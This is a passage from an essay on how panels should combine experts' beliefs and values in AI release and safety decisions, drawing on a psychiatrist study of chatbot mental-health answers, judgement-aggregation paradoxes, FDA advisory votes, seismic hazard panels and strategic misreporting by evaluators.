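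The comments show that reviewers read the same evidence differently. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers either. The Institute acknowledges a tension between letting experts choose how to weight the indicators and keeping their grades consistent. Companies may also reject the criteria. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral, which came last, said in response that the framework doesn't suit its approach to developing AI models.

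### Three psychiatrists and 360 chatbot answers

It is easier to see what an average hides when a panel's individual ratings are available. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, a study led from Stanford University, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate chatbot answers to people in distress. AI developers often treat the average of such ratings as the correct answer when they train or test a model, and the researchers wanted to know whether experts agree well enough to justify this.

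The team wrote the users' messages themselves and varied how severe the problem was and how openly the user described it. The messages covered risks such as a model supporting suicidal thoughts, going along with delusions or encouraging someone to keep using drugs. Four language models (GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2) each answered 90 messages, for a total of 360 answers.

The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing their differences. They then worked independently, without knowing which model had written which answer. Each rated all 360 answers on eight factors, using five-point scales, and together they produced 8,640 ratings. Two safety factors covered how severe any harm would be and how likely it was. The other six covered quality, including empathy, correctness and whether the answer made the chatbot's limits clear, a factor the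 study calls "boundaries". Afterwards, the researchers interviewed each psychiatrist for 45 to 60 minutes.

They measured agreement with the *intraclass correlation* and *Krippendorff's alpha*. The intraclass correlation estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from differences between the answers rather than between the raters. By the convention they used, a value below 0.40 is poor. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

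| Factor | Intraclass correlation, single rater | Intraclass correlation, average of three | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Empathy | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |
| All eight factors together | 0.269 | 0.525 | 0.147 |

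Active listening had the best agreement of the eight factors, but even there the reliability of a single psychiatrist's ratings was far below 0.40. Jafari and colleagues emphasise that the psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and their figures broadly support this. Ratings differed from the three-person mean by an average of 0.598 points for answers that risked supporting suicidal thoughts, compared with 0.461 for answers about attention disorders. The average was slightly higher, at 0.602, for answers that risked reinforcing hallucinations.

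Disagreement also depended on the model. For boundaries, the average distance was 0.921 points for GPT-5's answers and 0.758 for Grok-4's. A scorecard could therefore give two companies similar average scores even though its reviewers agree much more closely about one than the other.

Psychiatrists can rank the answers in the same order and still show low agreement on these measures, because both measures fall when one rater is consistently stricter than another. A constant gap can even make alpha negative. Something like this happened with boundaries. One psychiatrist, Rater C, gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2, while Rater A's ratings ranged from 3 to 5. Ratings that barely vary have little effect on which answers rank highest, so C's strictness would matter very little to a panel that only wanted to know which model did best, but a great deal to one with a pass mark.

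### Three ways to judge an answer

The interviews suggested that each psychiatrist had a consistent approach. Rater A put safety first and generally passed any answer that wouldn't actively hurt someone. Rater B cared most about whether an answer would keep people engaged and lead them to seek help, and considered a safe but cold answer a failure if it made the user close the chat. Rater C emphasised the user's culture and circumstances. Because a chatbot can't know these, C gave high marks for boundaries only if it reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. For boundaries, A was satisfied if the chatbot suggested professional help and didn't claim to offer therapy.

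Jafari and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't simply average such ratings, partly because the average may match no expert's clinical judgement. As with pooled beliefs, this objection is weak if the developer can't tell which expert is right. Their better argument is that averaging is a policy choice with unequal effects. Strict boundaries may stop some users from relying too heavily on a chatbot but drive away others who can't get help elsewhere. Averaging sets a trade-off between these groups that nobody has chosen or defended.

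They also doubt that more discussion would lead the psychiatrists to agree. A longer session might only teach them to conform, and any agreement would require someone to abandon a defensible view of good care. The researchers didn't test this, since they held only one practice session, and they accept that better calibration might remove some of the differences.

They propose instead averaging only the factors on which experts agree well enough, and asking experts to state their clinical approach before rating. The chatbot should be more cautious with the answers that divide experts most, or a person should review them. A service with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, could also give more weight to experts whose approach suits it.

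The study doesn't report whether averaging ever reversed a ranking that all three psychiatrists shared. We can't tell from its ratings either, because the psychiatrists gave no overall verdicts or weights for the eight factors. With equal weights, the averages can't reverse a shared ranking, since all three psychiatrists rated every answer on every factor. But the interviews suggest that their weights would differ, with A caring most about harm and B about empathy and practical next steps. The panel therefore seems to have had both disagreements that a reversal needs, though this doesn't show that one occurred.

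### Did the psychiatrists differ in values or in beliefs?

Jafari and colleagues describe the disagreement as normative, meaning it is about what a good answer ought to do. The dispute over boundaries supports this to some extent, because A and C could agree about everything a chatbot wrote and still apply different standards to it. But some of C's reasons were factual. C worried that users might be isolated and that nobody knew what they would do next or whom they could consult. If A expected most users to have a doctor or a friend to turn to, A and C could give different ratings even if they shared the same values.

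B's approach also depends on the prediction that a cold answer makes people give up on seeking help. Researchers could test this, and B might relax the standard if few people give up. B also said that raters have to imagine who will receive an answer and may imagine different people. Two psychiatrists who do this are assigning different probabilities to the states, even if they agree on how good or bad every outcome would be. The researchers add that the psychiatrists' prior opinions about using AI in mental health care probably affected their ratings, and such opinions can combine beliefs with values.

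The two safety factors could have helped to separate beliefs from values, because the likelihood of harm is a matter of belief and its severity is closer to a matter of value. However, the two ratings had a correlation of 0.914. The researchers conclude that the psychiatrists relied on an overall sense of risk instead of judging the factors separately.

The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the harm scales. It first says every scale runs from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), but later treats high harm ratings as signs of more harm. C's ratings averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood. If high ratings mean more harm, C thought almost every answer was about as harmful as the scale allowed, which fits the paper's description of C as the harshest critic but seems extreme. If high ratings mean less harm, C found the answers safer than the other two evaluators did and was stricter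 only about quality.

The study shows stable differences between the psychiatrists, but not whether those differences came from values or beliefs. It also can't show how much of the remaining disagreement was noise, because nobody rated the same answer twice. A follow-up could describe one particular user and ask each psychiatrist how likely that person is to seek help or come to harm after reading each answer and, separately, how good or bad each outcome would be. With both sets of numbers, the researchers could fill in a cross table and see whether disagreement about beliefs or about values had more effect on the ratings.

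### A majority for every claim and nobody for the conclusion

A scorecard can reverse a shared verdict only when its users disagree in both ways, but a checklist can do so even when its users want the same thing and apply the same rule. Nehring gives the example of three judges deciding whether a defendant owes damages. The law requires damages if and only if the defendant had a duty of care, was negligent, and caused the damage through that negligence.

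| | Duty | Negligence | Causation | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge I | yes | yes | no | no |
| Judge II | no | yes | yes | no |
| Judge III | yes | no | yes | no |
| Majority on each premise | yes | yes | yes | yes, by the legal rule |

Each judge thinks a different requirement is missing, so all three would deny damages. But each requirement has two votes in its favour, so a court that votes on them one at a time must award damages. Nehring adapted the example from a puzzle that Kornhauser and Sager described in 1986, in which votes on the premises conflict with the judges' votes on the outcome.

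The same thing can happen with a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Suppose the argument for releasing an AI system needs three claims: the tests would have found any dangerous abilities, the safeguards will withstand attacks, and the company could withdraw the system in time if something went wrong. Each of three evaluators doubts a different claim and accepts the other two. If they vote on each claim separately, each passes two to one and the panel approves the release, although every evaluator considers the case unsound.

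Like Nehring's investors, the panel combines its members' opinions about each part before it combines the parts. Nehring would let a group that is responsible to others override a conclusion all its members share in some such cases. A safety panel should still be reluctant to override that conclusion here, because all its evaluators believe the system lacks a protection it needs.

Yes-or-no answers also don't show how confident people are. An evaluator who is 80 per cent sure of each of three independent claims might tick all three boxes, but should be only about 51 per cent sure that all three are true. If a release requires more confidence than that, this evaluator would oppose it despite ticking every box, and no rule for counting the ticks could reveal this. Nehring's analysis excludes such cases by assuming that evaluators accept the conclusion whenever they accept the claims it depends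 on.

### When a larger majority helps

If a conclusion needs all of K claims, the panel can avoid the paradox by accepting a claim only when more than 1 − 1/K of its members support it. With three claims, the threshold is more than two thirds, so fewer than one third of the members reject any claim that passes. If all three pass, the members who reject at least one make up less than the whole panel. At least one member therefore accepts all three claims and the conclusion, so the panel can't approve a case that everyone rejects.

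For a panel of three, more than two thirds means all three. Whenever a panel has no more members than the safety case has claims, any member can veto any claim. A case with ten claims would require more than 90 per cent support for each, so on a panel of seven, a single objection to any claim would stop the release. Some companies might want a rule this strict, but it would be hard to use for a long checklist.

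The remedy fails when any one of several claims is enough to justify release. Suppose a release is acceptable if the system has no dangerous abilities, if its safeguards would block their use, or if only a few trusted customers will have access. Three evaluators each accept a different one of these claims and reject the other two. All three favour release, but each claim gets only one vote, so the two-thirds rule rejects every claim and the panel holds the system back. For this kind of argument, a panel of three must accept any claim that at least one member accepts. If an argument has three or more claims, no single set of voting thresholds works both when all the claims are necessary and when any one is enough.

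Pass marks are even harder. Suppose a panel of three uses a four-item checklist, on which a system passes if it meets at least two items.

| | Items accepted by evaluator 1, 2 and 3 | Every evaluator's verdict | Panel's verdict if an item needs one vote | Two votes | Three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | A and B; A and C; A and D | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| Second system | A; B; C | fail | pass | fail | fail |

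If one vote is enough to accept an item, the panel passes the second system, which every evaluator would fail. If an item needs two or three votes, the panel accepts only item A for the first system, so it fails a system that every evaluator would pass. Nehring proves that using different thresholds for different items doesn't help. With four or more items and a pass mark of more than one but fewer than all of them, any rule that decides each item separately can contradict a unanimous verdict, unless it makes one member a dictator. With three items and a pass mark of two, ordinary majority voting works.

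The result extends beyond pass marks. If a decision depends on at least five claims, and no single claim is necessary or sufficient, every rule of this kind except dictatorship can fail. Arguments that build up one claim at a time with "and" and "or" are easier to handle, although they can require very large majorities. In one of Nehring's examples with six claims, the panel could reject some claims only if about 90 per cent of its members rejected them.

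### Voting on the whole argument

The panel could vote directly on the conclusion instead of on the individual claims, which would always respect a unanimous verdict. In the three-judge case, however, the court would have to deny damages even though a majority had accepted every ground for awarding them. Similarly, a safety panel would tell a company not to release a system but be unable to name a claim that most of its members rejected.

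Nehring describes another method, the *maxmin rule*, which produces a consistent set of answers and respects unanimity. For each logically consistent set of answers to the premises and the conclusion, the panel counts the supporters of the least-supported answer. It then chooses the set with the highest count. Any set that contradicts a unanimous verdict contains an answer with no supporters, so its count is zero. Each member's own answers form a consistent set with a count of at least one, because that member supports every answer in it. The panel therefore never chooses a set that contradicts a unanimous verdict.

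This can make the answer to one question depend on opinions about another. Suppose seven evaluators consider a safety case that needs both adequate tests and adequate safeguards. The numbers come from Nehring's second court example, with the claims changed.

| | Accept the tests | Accept the safeguards | Accept both | Maxmin result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | tests inadequate, safeguards adequate |
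| After two evaluators change their minds about the tests | 5 of 7 | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | tests adequate, safeguards inadequate |

The panel's verdict on the safeguards has changed from adequate to inadequate, although no member has changed their mind about them. Once a majority accepts the tests, the panel can reject the release without contradicting itself only if it judges the safeguards inadequate. Nehring thinks this looks like an excuse found after the fact, because evidence about one claim is irrelevant to the other. The company might then spend months improving safeguards that most of the panel already considered adequate.

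### Giving each claim to a specialist

A panel may instead let the person who knows most about each claim decide it. Nehring discusses an example from Dietrich and List that shows the danger. Suppose a release needs both adequate tests and adequate safeguards. A testing specialist accepts the tests but doubts the safeguards, and a security specialist does the reverse. If each decides only the claim in their own field, the panel accepts both claims and approves a release that both specialists oppose.

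Nehring proves that any two claims decided by entirely separate groups can produce this conflict, as long as accepting another claim never counts against the conclusion. Letting everyone vote but giving specialists extra votes in their own fields doesn't solve the problem, because if the panel decides each claim by weighted majority, each member's vote must have the same weight on every claim for the panel to be sure of respecting unanimity.

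The proofs apply whether or not the members have shared what they know, but the conflict is less worrying if they haven't. Specialists usually know more about their own subjects, so the conflict may only mean that they haven't talked to each other. If the security specialist can answer the testing specialist's doubts about the safeguards, and the testing specialist can do the same for the tests, both may come to support the release. If their doubts remain after they have heard the evidence, the panel has less reason to defer to each specialist merely because the claim is in their field.

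## Reporting individual verdicts, a pooled score or both

The Future of Life Institute keeps the individual grades behind its AI Safety Index confidential, so outsiders can't check them for reversals. Publishing every grade with the reviewer's name would help, but companies would then know which reviewers gave them a failing grade.

### The case for a single score

A company acting on a panel's advice must either release a system or hold it. If it receives Rosa's vote to release and Karim's vote to hold, it may follow whichever suits its business. The company has less opportunity to do this if the panel agrees beforehand on a rule for combining the votes and reports only the result.

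But a company can take one number from a report that contains several. A single score also doesn't show which rule produced it, and Rosa and Karim's panel would release under one rule but hold under another.

A pooled score also combines what all the evaluators know. Clemen and Winkler (1999) write that people consult several experts about a risk simply to get as much information as possible, and averaging the experts' probabilities cancels some of their individual mistakes. That is a good reason to calculate a pooled score, but it doesn't justify withholding the individual probabilities, which readers could average themselves but can't recover from the average. A pooled 20 per cent may come from two evaluators who both say 20, or from one who says 1 and another who says 39. A company that would release at anything below 25 per cent should want to know the difference, because in the second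 case one evaluator puts the risk above its threshold.

The argument that pooling protects evaluators from pressure is stronger. Evaluators may depend on a company for access or future work, and may soften a verdict that carries their name. A pooled score gives them some protection, but less than it seems to. On a panel of two, Rosa knows that she reported 10 per cent, so she can work out from a published average of 20 that Karim reported 30. And if readers learn that a verdict was unanimous, they know how everybody voted.

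A panel can also publish individual verdicts without names. This works better on a large panel than on a small one, where the reasons may reveal which verdict came from the only security specialist. The chair could try to hide this by shuffling the beliefs and utilities separately, so that readers can't tell which go together. But pooling reverses a shared ranking because it ignores those pairings, so readers need them to understand a reversal.

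### The case for separate verdicts

Neither Alice nor Bob wanted to hold, but if their panel reports only that holding leads by 1.55 points, readers will assume that at least one of them did. Adding two lines to the report, one for each verdict, would prevent that mistake.

Separate verdicts also show how widely opinions vary. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, a study of two flame retardants, notes that experts' opinions are often more diverse than consensus documents such as risk assessments suggest. Its method recorded arguments that only one or a few people made, which an average would have left out.

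Some readers will want to weigh the evaluators differently or apply their own values. A regulator that considers a failed release far worse than Rosa does can combine her and Karim's probabilities with its own utilities. It can't do that with a finished score, which already combines the probabilities with somebody else's utilities. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river restoration, found that differences between experts' valuations and weights ranged from slight to considerable. It suggests that decision makers may do better to analyse how each expert's judgement affects the result than to combine the judgements.

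Reporting individual verdicts lets readers pick the one they like. A company that wants to release its system can quote Rosa and leave out Karim. But if the report prints both verdicts on the same page, anyone who reads it can expose the omission. A company can also use a pooled score selectively, by quoting the recommendation without saying how narrow the margin was.

A harder objection is that verdicts alone may mislead even a careful reader. "Two votes for release, none against" accurately describes Alice and Bob's panel, but most people would take it to mean that two experts had confirmed each other's reasoning. The tally hides that Alice and Bob expect opposite things to happen, just as a pooled score would hide that both reject the panel's recommendation. So separate verdicts are much more useful when each comes with the evaluator's probabilities and utilities, or at least with reasons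 that show what the evaluator expects and wants.

### Named votes at the US drug regulator

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on drugs and then makes its own decisions. In its non-binding guide *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the agency generally rejects secret ballots because the public should be able to connect each expert with his or her opinion. Soon after a vote, the committee reads out every member's name and vote and adds them to the public record. Members may then explain their votes.

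The agency deals with pressure on members by having them all vote at the same moment, for instance by holding up cards. They discuss the question first, so that they have heard any point that might change their minds. If they voted in turn, later voters might follow earlier ones without noticing, especially in front of a passionate audience. Voting simultaneously protects members from each other's influence, but not from a manufacturer or patient group that remembers how they voted.

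A vote in April 2026 shows why the explanations matter. A committee of cancer specialists voted 6–3 against camizestrant, an AstraZeneca breast cancer drug, when asked whether it gave patients a clinically meaningful benefit. McKenzie reports in *First FDA ODAC meeting without Pazdur highlights conceptual challenges with trial* that a former FDA official who attended without a vote said panel members kept returning to the lack of a survival benefit, although AstraZeneca hadn't designed its trial to detect one reliably. She would have voted yes, as the acting chair did, because she considered delaying the cancer's progression meaningful in itself. So the dispute seems to have been at least partly about what counts as a benefit, which can't be inferred from the tally.

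Publishing the votes doesn't stop others from simplifying them. RAPS's *FDA advisory committee backs two controversial peptides* (2026) reports a vote of 8–6 with one abstention. The headline describes a divided committee as supportive, though readers can still find the vote count in the article.

Defenders of the votes mostly rely on argument. FDA officials said at a February 2024 conference that votes make a committee's deliberations clearer (Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society [RAPS], 2024). The consumer newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills argues that without a vote, the agency or the manufacturer could more easily spin the discussion. It also argues that a vote would make the agency more likely to explain publicly why it departed from the committee's advice.

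The FDA sometimes decides against its advisory committees' votes. BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025* cites figures from the investment bank Jefferies, which found that the agency did so in three of seven decisions in 2025, compared with 16 per cent between 2020 and 2024. Seven is a small number, and the figures don't compare meetings with and without votes, so they can't show whether voting improves decisions. But Jefferies could calculate these rates only because the committees published their votes.

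### Climate scientists without an average

A panel can also publish each expert's probabilities without an average. For *Subjective Judgments by Climate Experts* (1995), M. Granger Morgan and David Keith interviewed 16 climate scientists about quantities such as how much the planet would warm, and reported each scientist's probabilities separately. The interviews show how much the scientists differed, but not whether policymakers decide better with separate estimates than with an average.

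Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, argued against routinely combining such estimates. He objected that an average treats the share of experts who hold a view as if it were the chance that the view is right. If twelve of sixteen scientists trained on the same type of model, their agreement may reflect that training more than the climate.

Averages are also least informative when evaluators disagree about the decision, which is when an average matters most. Suppose a company will release a system if the chance of failure is below 25 per cent. If every evaluator's estimate is below that, the company doesn't need the average. If some estimates are above 25 per cent and others below, the average gives an answer but hides that the answer depends on which evaluators the company believes. The company still has to choose, and the average may be its best guess,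 but it should know that the average is only a guess.

### One distribution for a whole field

Panels that estimate earthquake risks for nuclear plants publish a pooled result, but they don't claim that it is any member's opinion. Two large American studies in the 1980s reached significantly different results for plants in the central and eastern United States. Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues (1998), in *Use of Technical Expert Panels*, reviewed past studies and concluded that such differences often came more from how the panels worked than from the science.

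Budnitz and colleagues distinguish four things on which experts might agree. The experts might all believe the same model or value, or the same probability distribution. They might instead agree that one combined distribution fairly represents the views of their group, or those of the whole scientific community. Budnitz and colleagues aim for the last of these, which is potentially the easiest to reach because experts can agree on what seismologists think without changing their own minds about earthquakes.

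Each expert on such a panel first documents their own interpretation and takes responsibility for it, then estimates how opinion is divided among all informed specialists. A facilitator, usually a team of two or three people, combines these estimates and has to defend the result. The panel therefore produces both a pooled distribution and a record of individual views.

Asking panel members how many specialists share a view helps when an expert's view is extreme. In one earlier study, an expert was certain that earthquakes of the highest intensity would strike throughout the north-eastern United States. On a panel of five with equal weights, that opinion alone would make the pooled probability at least 20 per cent. But if the panel members, including this expert, agree that only one specialist in a hundred shares the view, the facilitator can give it a weight of 1 per cent. Budnitz and colleagues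 reserve this treatment for experts who can't support an unusual view with data or reasoning that the others find solid.

They justify equal weights only when the experts are equally informed and credible, and either fully independent or about equally dependent on one another. Experts in one field are rarely independent, so the panels hold workshops to give everyone the same data and have them examine the same models.

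The method has spread to studies in Canada, Switzerland, South Africa, Spain and Japan, but its users can't measure how well it works. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) admits in its 2018 *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* that no quantitative test can prove that a panel has captured the range of defensible views. The NRC relies instead on independent reviewers and on records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the analysis. A National Academies review panel found the original guidance on combining opinions hard to follow.

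AI safety panels would have more trouble with this method than seismologists do. They would first have to decide who belongs to the informed community, and critics could reasonably object to any answer. A young field may also be wrong as a whole, in which case the client most needs to hear from the lone dissenter.

### Leaving the values to the client

The earthquake panels estimate how likely the ground is to shake and let others decide how much risk is acceptable at a nuclear plant. Members of a safety panel could likewise report only their probabilities and evidence, and whoever is accountable for the decision would publish one set of utilities.

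Suppose a regulator assigns a utility of 20 to a release that goes well, −75 to one that goes badly and 0 to holding the release. Release is worth it when the chance of failure is below 20/95, or about 21 per cent. If Rosa reports 10 per cent and Karim reports 30, the linear pool is 20 per cent, and the regulator allows the release by a margin of about one point. Everyone can see where the limit came from and how close the decision was.

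With a single set of utilities, the cross table has only one row. A linear pool gives that row's average, which can't favour holding if every entry favours release. This guarantee requires a linear pool of the final states' probabilities. A geometric pool can still contradict every evaluator's verdict, as it did with the two engineers who wanted the same thing. If the panel averages the probabilities of several separate claims and then multiplies the averages, it can repeat the mistake of Nehring's investors.

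This guarantee covers what each evaluator's belief implies under the regulator's values, not what the evaluators would prefer. If the regulator chose the average of Alice's and Bob's utilities, holding would beat releasing by 1.8 points on Alice's belief and by 1.3 on Bob's. Both reports would then lead to a decision to hold, even though Alice and Bob would both vote to release. Under this design, they don't get that vote, which is easier to accept if the person who sets the utilities answers to the people at risk. A regulator has a better claim to set the utilities than a company that will profit from the release.

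The utilities should also be public before the reports come in, because a client who sees the probabilities first can easily choose a utility that produces the decision it already wanted. With the pool at 20 per cent, for example, valuing a bad release at −75 leads to release, while valuing it at −85 lowers the limit to 19 per cent and leads to holding.

The main drawback appears when facts and values are hard to separate. Alice values a field with few developers partly because she thinks it is easier to oversee. If the regulator sets the utility of "few developers", it has to judge for itself whether such a field is easier to oversee, and Alice may know more about that. It could instead value only avoiding a catastrophe, and ask Alice and Bob how likely each option is to avoid one overall. On the earlier figures, the regulator would then choose release, whereas averaging their utilities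 led it to hold. The decision therefore depends on where someone draws the line between facts and values, and they have to draw it before anyone reports a probability.

Differing definitions cause similar problems. Rosa may count a failure only when somebody obtains dangerous help, while Karim counts every breach of the safeguards. Their probabilities would then refer to different events. An evaluator's values can also unintentionally affect their probabilities, as may have happened when the three psychiatrists rated the likelihood of harm.

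### How evaluators can move a pool

Evaluators who care about the decision also have a reason to misreport their beliefs. Under the regulator's utilities, Karim's 30 per cent makes release 8.5 points worse than holding. If he reports it honestly, the pool is 20 per cent and the release goes ahead. If he reports 35 instead, the pool rises to 22.5 and the regulator holds the system back.

Rosa might expect this and report 5 per cent, which would bring the pool back to 20. But she can't report less than zero, and even if she reports zero, Karim gets the hold he wants with any report above about 42 per cent. The low limit favours whoever wants to hold. On an equally weighted panel of up to four, a single member who reports 100 per cent raises the average to at least 25, so every member has a veto.

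Neither of them needs a selfish motive to exaggerate. Chambers, Echenique and Hayashi (2024), in *Manipulation of Belief Aggregation Rules*, study people who share the same utility and disagree only about probabilities, which the single set of utilities is supposed to ensure. These people still exaggerate, because each thinks the group will do better if it acts on his or her belief.

Their main example concerns public investment, but a safety budget works the same way. Suppose a company divides its budget between two threats, exactly one of which will occur, and everybody agrees that the benefit is the logarithm of the amount spent on the one that occurs. The best share for each threat then equals its probability. One evaluator gives the first threat a 60 per cent chance and the other gives it 80. If both report honestly, the company spends 70 per cent of its budget on that threat. The first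 evaluator thinks this is too much and reports a lower number, while the second thinks it is too little and reports a higher one.

When two evaluators' reports are averaged, an evaluator who wants the average to match their own belief reports twice that belief minus the other's report, within the limits of 0 and 100 per cent. Suppose the first evaluator believes 60 per cent and the second believes a higher figure. Once the first reports 20 and the second reports 100, the average is 60 and neither can gain by changing their report. For any two different beliefs, the final pool is the median of the two beliefs and 50 per cent. If Alice believes 20 per cent and Bob believes 70, they end up reporting 0 and 100, which gives a pool of 50 instead of the 45 that honest reports would give.

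For n evaluators and two states, the pool becomes the median of their n beliefs and the numbers 1/n, 2/n, up to (n − 1)/n. Chambers and colleagues prove that this result equals the odds at a racetrack where everybody bets the same total amount. When a danger is rare, the pool can equal the panel's highest estimate. Suppose five evaluators believe that the chance is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 15 per cent. Honest reports would average 5 per cent, but the median of these beliefs and 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent is 15. The pool reaches 15 because the first four evaluators report zero and the most worried reports 75. These published reports make the members look far more divided than they are.

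Exaggeration can also harm everybody. Suppose there are three states, and one evaluator gives them probabilities of 50, 50 and 0 per cent while the other gives them 0, 50 and 50. Honest reports would produce a pool of 25, 50 and 25 per cent. Strategic reports lead to a pool of one third for each state, which both evaluators consider worse.

These results assume that the evaluators know each other's beliefs while the decision maker doesn't, and that the evaluators care only about the decision. Most real evaluators also care about their reputations and know less about their colleagues' beliefs, so they will probably exaggerate less. Reporting each verdict separately gives them another reason not to exaggerate, because an evaluator who reports 75 per cent has to show evidence for that number, whereas a pooled report hides an inflated number in the average. If each evaluator kept the same numbered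 label across reports, readers could check that evaluator's forecasts without knowing their name, although a long record may eventually reveal who they are.

With two states and an odd number of evaluators, the panel could use the median report. Evaluators can't pull the median towards their own beliefs by exaggerating. In the example, the median would be 3 per cent, and the evaluator at 15 would gain nothing by saying 75. The median also lies between the lowest and highest reports, so if the panel uses one set of utilities, the median can't contradict a verdict that all the reports support. But the panel would then ignore how far the most worried member is from the rest, even if that member has found something the others missed. With three or more states, Chambers and colleagues leave open whether any rule other than a fixed answer or a dictatorship makes honest reporting the best choice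 for every evaluator.

Evaluators who also report utilities can exaggerate those too. Karim could write −900 where he means −90 and dominate any average that doesn't rescale his numbers. Chambers and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Bahel and Sprumont on groups that can choose any plan and whose members differ in both beliefs and tastes. The theorem shows that if a rule always follows a unanimous favourite and never rewards misreporting, one member must decide what happens in each state.

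### A sample report

A short report can give both the panel's result and everything a reader needs to check it. This one covers whether a company should release a model's weights or hold them back. It uses Alice's and Bob's numbers without their names.

| | Evaluator 1 | Evaluator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | release | release |
| Chance that release spreads development | 20% | 70% |
| Chance that release entrenches the leader | 80% | 30% |
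| Utility of holding, in each case | 10 and 3 | 2 and 9 |
| Utility of release, in each case | 1 and 6 | 9 and 2 |
| Main reason | Rivals will probably stop training their own models, and a small field is easier to oversee. | New groups will probably enter the field, and one company shouldn't have so much power. |
| Would switch to holding if | the chance of spreading development were above 25% | the chance of spreading development were below 50% |
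| Evidence | the shared file | the shared file |

The next part is the cross table, which again shows holding's lead over release.

| | Evaluator 1's belief | Evaluator 2's belief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1's utilities | −0.6 | +5.4 | +2.4 |
| Evaluator 2's utilities | +4.2 | −2.8 | +0.7 |
| Average | +1.8 | +1.3 | +1.55 |

The report ends with the results, all of which use equal weights.

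| Result | |
|---|---|
| Verdicts | 2 for release, 0 for holding |
| Pooled chance that release spreads development | 45% |
| Beliefs and utilities averaged separately | hold, by 1.55 |
| Evaluators' own expected utilities averaged | release, by 1.70 |
| Reversal flag | yes, for every evaluator |
| Warning | The evaluators expect opposite effects. No shared belief would lead both to prefer release. |

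The flag appears when all the verdicts favour one option and the separate averages favour the other. It shows that the choice of method will settle the decision, but not which method to choose. The row of switching points shows that Evaluator 1 would change sides if the chance of spreading development rose only from 20 to just over 25 per cent, so better evidence about how rivals would react could easily end the agreement. The company should look for that evidence before it debates which method to use.

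The evidence row matters because the cross table doesn't show what each evaluator has seen. After Rosa and Karim's separate tests, for example, every entry in their table would have favoured release, although their combined evidence supported holding. If two evaluators list different evidence, the panel should have them share it and report again before calculating anything.

### How to read a cross table

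The signs in the table show what kind of disagreement a panel has.

| Pattern | What it means | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Every entry favours the same option | The agreement survives any exchange of beliefs or utilities | Check for private evidence, then accept the verdict |
| Each column favours one option throughout, but the columns differ | The choice depends on whose belief is right | Gather evidence |
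| Each row favours one option throughout, but the rows differ | The choice depends on whose values count | Ask the accountable authority to decide |
| All verdicts agree, and every row average favours the other option | Reversal for every evaluator | Investigate the factual dispute |
| All verdicts agree, and only some row averages and the overall average favour the other option | Reversal in the average only | Check the common scale for utilities |
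| All verdicts and the overall average agree, but some other entries don't | The panel agrees, but its members might not if they shared a belief | Publish the reasons with the verdict |

Rosa and Karim's original disagreement fits the second pattern, because each would switch sides if they accepted the other's probability. The company should test the safeguards again, but it doesn't need to discuss how bad a failure would be.

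Many tables won't fit any of these patterns. If the verdicts differ and the signs vary within both rows and columns, the members' disagreements about facts and values both affect the verdicts, and resolving only one disagreement may not settle the decision. The sign of a small entry also deserves less weight. Evaluator 1's −0.6 would become positive if a single utility changed by about a point, and few people can state their utilities that precisely.

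### Larger panels and longer lists of options

For each pair of options, a panel of n evaluators has a table of n² entries, which is 49 for seven evaluators and 400 for twenty. The extra entries don't require extra interviews, because a spreadsheet can calculate them all from each person's one belief and one set of utilities. With ten options, the panel needs only nine tables, each comparing one option with holding. Readers can get the other 36 comparisons by subtracting one table from another.

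The full table for a panel of twenty has 400 entries, too many for most readers, but the panel could print the twenty verdicts, the row and column averages and the overall average. These 61 numbers are enough to raise the flag and to tell the two kinds of reversal apart. The panel should also state what share of all the entries favours each option, since the averages can hide a few strong disagreements. It can put the beliefs and utilities in a data file, with each evaluator's belief still attached to that evaluator's utilities.

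Merging evaluators into groups, such as company staff and outside experts, would shorten the table further, but it is safe only if the members of each group have similar beliefs or similar utilities. Merging Alice and Bob into a single entry, for instance, would hide that both had voted to release.
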